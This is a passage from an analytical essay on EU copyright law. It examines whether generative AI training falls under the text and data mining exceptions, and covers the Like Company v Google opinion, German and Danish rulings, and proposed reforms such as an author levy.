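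The European Copyright Society had identified this weakness of the lawful-access condition in January 2017. A publisher that can't ban mining can still refuse access, grant it only on conditions, or include the value of mining in the subscription price. The Society warned that many research organisations would be unable to license every database relevant to a project. Article 7(1) doesn't help, because it overrides a contractual ban on mining but doesn't limit the price or oblige the publisher to offer a contract. Incomplete access matters more for mining than for reading. A reader who lacks a few journals can often manage with the others, but a search for a rare side effect may miss it if the relevant case reports are in journals the university couldn't afford.

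## Generative AI training and the institute's later views

The pharmacologist's mining produces a table of numbers, which is no substitute for an article. Companies that develop generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) make similar copies but use them to train a model. A language model's developer collects a huge amount of text, converts it to a standard format and splits it into short pieces. The model then predicts each piece from the ones before it, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The trained model can answer questions about articles and write new ones.

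### Whether training is mining

Article 4 of the 2019 Directive doesn't mention AI training. Developers rely on the directive's wide definition of mining, which includes any automated search for correlations in text. Predicting the next word depends on correlations between words, so training fits the definition fairly easily. If training counts as mining, a commercial developer needs only lawful access to the works, provided the rightholders haven't opted out.

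The EU's 2024 AI Act supports this reading. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. Recital 105 states that developers may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse training material, and that they need permission to mine works whose rightholders have opted out. Under recital 106, the duty to have such a policy applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

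The duty would make little sense if Article 4 never applied to training, because nobody needs to opt out of an exception that doesn't apply. But this isn't conclusive, because "retrieve and analyse" could refer only to collecting and preparing the data, and the AI Act didn't amend the 2019 Directive.

Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 study that training generative AI is not mining. In their view, mining extracts the information that a text conveys, while training also uses how the author expressed it. A German alliance of authors' organisations commissioned the study. The European Copyright Society accepted that the mining exceptions can cover some operations in AI training but did not conclude that they cover all of them.

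Dornis and Stober's objection also affects the institute's argument, since the comparison with reading is most convincing when the miner takes only facts. To write, a language model must also learn word order and phrasing. But copyright protects neither facts nor an author's general style. A model can therefore learn how thrillers usually begin without taking anything that belongs to any one novelist, though it probably has taken something if it can reproduce the first page of a particular thriller.

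Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, go further in the other direction and argue that training is not in itself reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression. Google funded their study, and they acknowledge that more evidence about the technical steps would be useful. Even if they are right, the developer would still need Article 4 for its collection of downloaded articles, because those are ordinary copies.

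### The three-step test

An exception whose wording covers training must also pass the three-step test, a general safeguard from international law that the 2016 proposal had already included. Article 7(2) of the 2019 Directive applies the test to text and data mining. The exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder.

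All three requirements must be met, and The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that courts should assess them in this order. It also argues that the mining exceptions don't permit all unlicensed AI development, and that Article 7(2) adds nothing new because every exception is already subject to the three-step test.

The second step of the three-step test is the hardest to satisfy. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that AI output can replace the original works and so affect their normal exploitation, and that applying the mining exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test. On this view, a newspaper that loses readers to a chatbot has suffered the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent.

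If the newspaper loses readers because the chatbot repeats its articles, the output causes the damage, and the newspaper may be able to sue over it. If the loss is instead the fee it could have charged for training, the argument becomes circular, as it did with mining licences in general. If opting out works in practice, it also weakens the objection, because a publisher who wants to sell licences can withdraw its articles from the exception.

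### The first court rulings

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of links to images, each paired with a description. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs to check whether the description matched it. A Hamburg court dismissed his claim in 2024, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. *Text and data mining for AI training*, a review of the cases by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that the appeal ruling required an opt-out that machines can interpret. The ruling concerned only steps before training, so it supports the view that assembling a dataset is mining but leaves open whether training is.

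Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous to rightholders. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup*, the court held that a clear, accessible policy on a website in standard HTML was a valid opt-out, and that the rightholder didn't need to put it in robots.txt, the file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. The two rulings may be consistent, because LAION made its copy in 2021, when software was worse at interpreting ordinary sentences. But a photographer could reasonably be unsure which wording protects her.

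On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works. According to *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), an article by the consultancy Aera, the court treated song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models as reproductions and rejected the text and data mining defence. The court's reasoning fits the distinction between learning patterns and storing text, since analysing lyrics doesn't require a model that can reproduce them. But a developer can't easily tell in advance which texts its model will memorise, so the ruling makes training risky even for a company that respects every opt-out.

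### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice arose from an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the Hungarian website operator Like Company published the article in July 2023, and a user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise it. Gemini's answer included the dimensions of a pool that the article had not mentioned. Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 Directive created for the online use of press publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

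A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society considered the case a potential landmark and urged the Court to be cautious. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a ruling before the judges deliberate.

Advocate General Szpunar considers the training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His reasons are that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He answered the questions anyway for completeness. In *Opinion of Advocate General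 Szpunar* (2026), he finds that training on protected works involves reproductions, contrary to Bonadio and Guadamuz's view, but that the mining exception generally permits them. He bases this on the exception's wording, context and purpose, and finds that the three-step test does not call for a different interpretation. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

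The permission has two limits, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises:

- Developers must have lawful access, so they may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protection.
- They must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own signal for this purpose. A website's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) can reliably understand them.

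Szpunar's opinion states that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, as Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. But Szpunar also states that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright doesn't protect against competition as such. If so, a loss of licence fees is not enough to fail the three-step test.

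Schrepel found 34 such statements, 18 of them without a source. He mainly criticises the claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search. Schrepel points out that the opinion itself acknowledges this. His criticism is convincing for articles that a chatbot retrieves while answering a question, but less so for training, which publishers can object to separately through Google-Extended.

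Szpunar would protect an article's expression, but not its facts, from use in a chatbot's answers. In his view, a chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or it fails to take credible and effective measures against such use. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasised this part of the opinion, while a Google spokesperson quoted in AFP's *IA* (2026) welcomed the part on training.

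The Court usually follows its Advocates General but doesn't have to. AFP expected a judgment within about six months, and the Court had not ruled by early December 2026. If it agrees that the training questions are inadmissible, it may not answer them, and national courts would have only Szpunar's provisional view for guidance.

### The 2017 draft applied to AI training

Hilty and Richter wrote before generative AI was in wide use, so their draft's treatment of it has to be inferred from the wording. They replaced only Article 3 of the 2016 proposal, so the Commission's broad definition of mining would presumably have applied. On Szpunar's reading of that definition, training would then have counted as mining under the draft too.

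Suppose an AI developer subscribes to a newspaper's digital archive under a contract that bans training. Under Article 4, the ban is an effective opt-out, but under the institute's draft it would be unenforceable, and the developer could train on the whole archive for the price of a subscription. The newspaper could raise the price, but it couldn't refuse permission to a paying subscriber. However, the draft allowed copies only "for the sole purpose of text and data mining", so it probably wouldn't have protected a model that stored whole articles and reproduced them on request.

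The draft would also give more freedom to developers that collect freely available web pages. Such pages probably count as lawfully accessible, since their owners have opened them to everyone. An instruction in robots.txt would then have no legal effect on mining, because the draft allows mining without the rightholder's consent. A site's owner could limit the crawler's speed to protect the server, but couldn't block the crawler just because they objected to AI. The draft would still not allow the mining of pirate copies, which Szpunar's reading of Article 4 also excludes.

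The draft is narrower than Article 4 for those who make datasets for others. It covers only people who do the mining themselves, so a company could not copy and normalise a million articles for other developers to train on. Article 4 permits copies "for the purposes of text and data mining" without specifying whose mining, so it arguably covers the copying, though not the distribution of the copies. LAION might have been safe under either text because it analysed the images itself and published links rather than the images.

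The draft would therefore have favoured developers large enough to collect their own data over small ones that depend on shared datasets, an awkward result for a proposal intended partly to help start-ups. More importantly, it would have given authors neither a right to refuse nor any payment. That was easier to defend when mining typically produced statistical tables, such as tables of side effects, which don't reduce a journal's readership. With generative AI, an illustrator can lose commissions to a model trained on her drawings.

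### Drexl's proposal for a levy

Josef Drexl, a director of the institute, addresses this loss in *EU Copyright Reform*, a paper of May 2026. He wrote it under his own name, not as an institute position statement like that of 2017. Drexl (2026) warns that generative AI can produce content comparable to protected works at much lower cost, which threatens the livelihoods of many creative professionals. He adds that democracy could suffer too if they were driven out of the market. He wants reform to balance the interests of authors and publishers while preserving incentives to develop AI and the competitiveness of the European AI sector.

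Drexl distinguishes imitation competition from substitution competition. A machine-written thriller that copies the characters and phrasing of a particular novel would be imitation, while one that resembles no particular novel but sells for a tenth of the price would be substitution. Copyright can provide a remedy for imitation if the copying is close enough, but not for substitution, because the new book copies no protected expression.

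He therefore proposes a levy on AI providers, to be paid to authors whether or not the providers used their works. Authors wouldn't have to prove that a model's training data included their books, which they can rarely find out. Providers that trained only on old or licensed texts would also have to pay, since their output competes with living authors too. Many EU countries already charge a roughly similar levy on blank discs and copying devices, which buyers pay whether or not they copy any music.

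The levy on devices compensates for copying that the law allows, on the assumption that many buyers will make copies. Drexl's levy is unusual because it would compensate for competition, which copyright does not normally regulate, as Szpunar pointed out. A translator who loses work to software may deserve help, but so may a call-centre worker, and it isn't obvious why only authors should receive a payment. Drexl's concern for democracy is a reason to single out journalists, but a weaker reason to single out people who write advertising copy.

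Distribution is another difficulty. A levy of 2% on €1 billion of AI revenue would raise €20 million. Split equally among a million authors, that would be €20 each before administrative costs, too little to save anyone's livelihood. Paying more to successful authors would concentrate the money on those who need it least. A much higher rate could help more, but providers would probably pass some of it on to customers, and it would be hardest on small European developers, whose competitiveness Drexl wants to preserve.

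A levy could still fit the 2017 statement, because Hilty and Richter wanted to remove the rightholder's power to refuse mining, and a levy doesn't restore that power. Neither Drexl's levy nor the 2017 draft depends on authors noticing that someone has used their work. A legislature could combine the two by letting anyone with lawful access to works train AI on them while requiring AI providers to pay.

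### The rival remedies and the EU's review

The least disruptive alternative is to keep Article 4 and make opting out easier. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) calls the EU's opt-out balanced but argues that it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training. But such a signal works only on websites that the rightholder controls. An author whose book appears on another website without permission can't edit that site's robots.txt, and a new opt-out doesn't remove her book from a model already trained on it.

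Biga also argues that copyright still applies to what an AI system generates, so the training stage may not be the best place to protect authors. This is a fair point about imitation, as the GEMA case illustrates, but applying copyright to outputs does not protect authors from substitution, the loss that Drexl's levy addresses.

Under an opt-in rule, developers would have to ask before using any work. This would give authors the most control, and those with valuable archives could charge for access. Biga objects that developers would need a licence for every piece of content. Collecting societies could reduce the burden by licensing many works at once, and Szpunar accepts that a tariff may be preferable to individual agreements where transaction costs are high. But such a tariff is payment for the use of works, so unlike Drexl's levy, it requires some record of what the developer used. The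 AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary may not be detailed enough to show whether a particular novel was included. One proposed solution is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. Biga counts such a presumption among the barriers that the present system avoids.

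The European Parliament, which can't propose legislation itself, called in its 2026 report for the Commission to start reforming EU copyright law, and Drexl presents his paper as a contribution to that reform. Under Article 30 of the 2019 Directive, the Commission was to review the directive no sooner than 7 June 2026, and it has since issued a call for evidence for an impact assessment on copyright. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, replied that the Commission should resist attempts to narrow the mining exceptions for generative AI. It cited their swift adoption into national law as proof that they work, but this is weak evidence, since member states were obliged to adopt them.

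The Commission normally completes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, and the Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. The 2016 proposal took more than two and a half years to become the 2019 Directive, and member states had another two years to apply it. If a new law took about as long, courts would still be deciding training disputes under the current Article 4 around the end of the decade.
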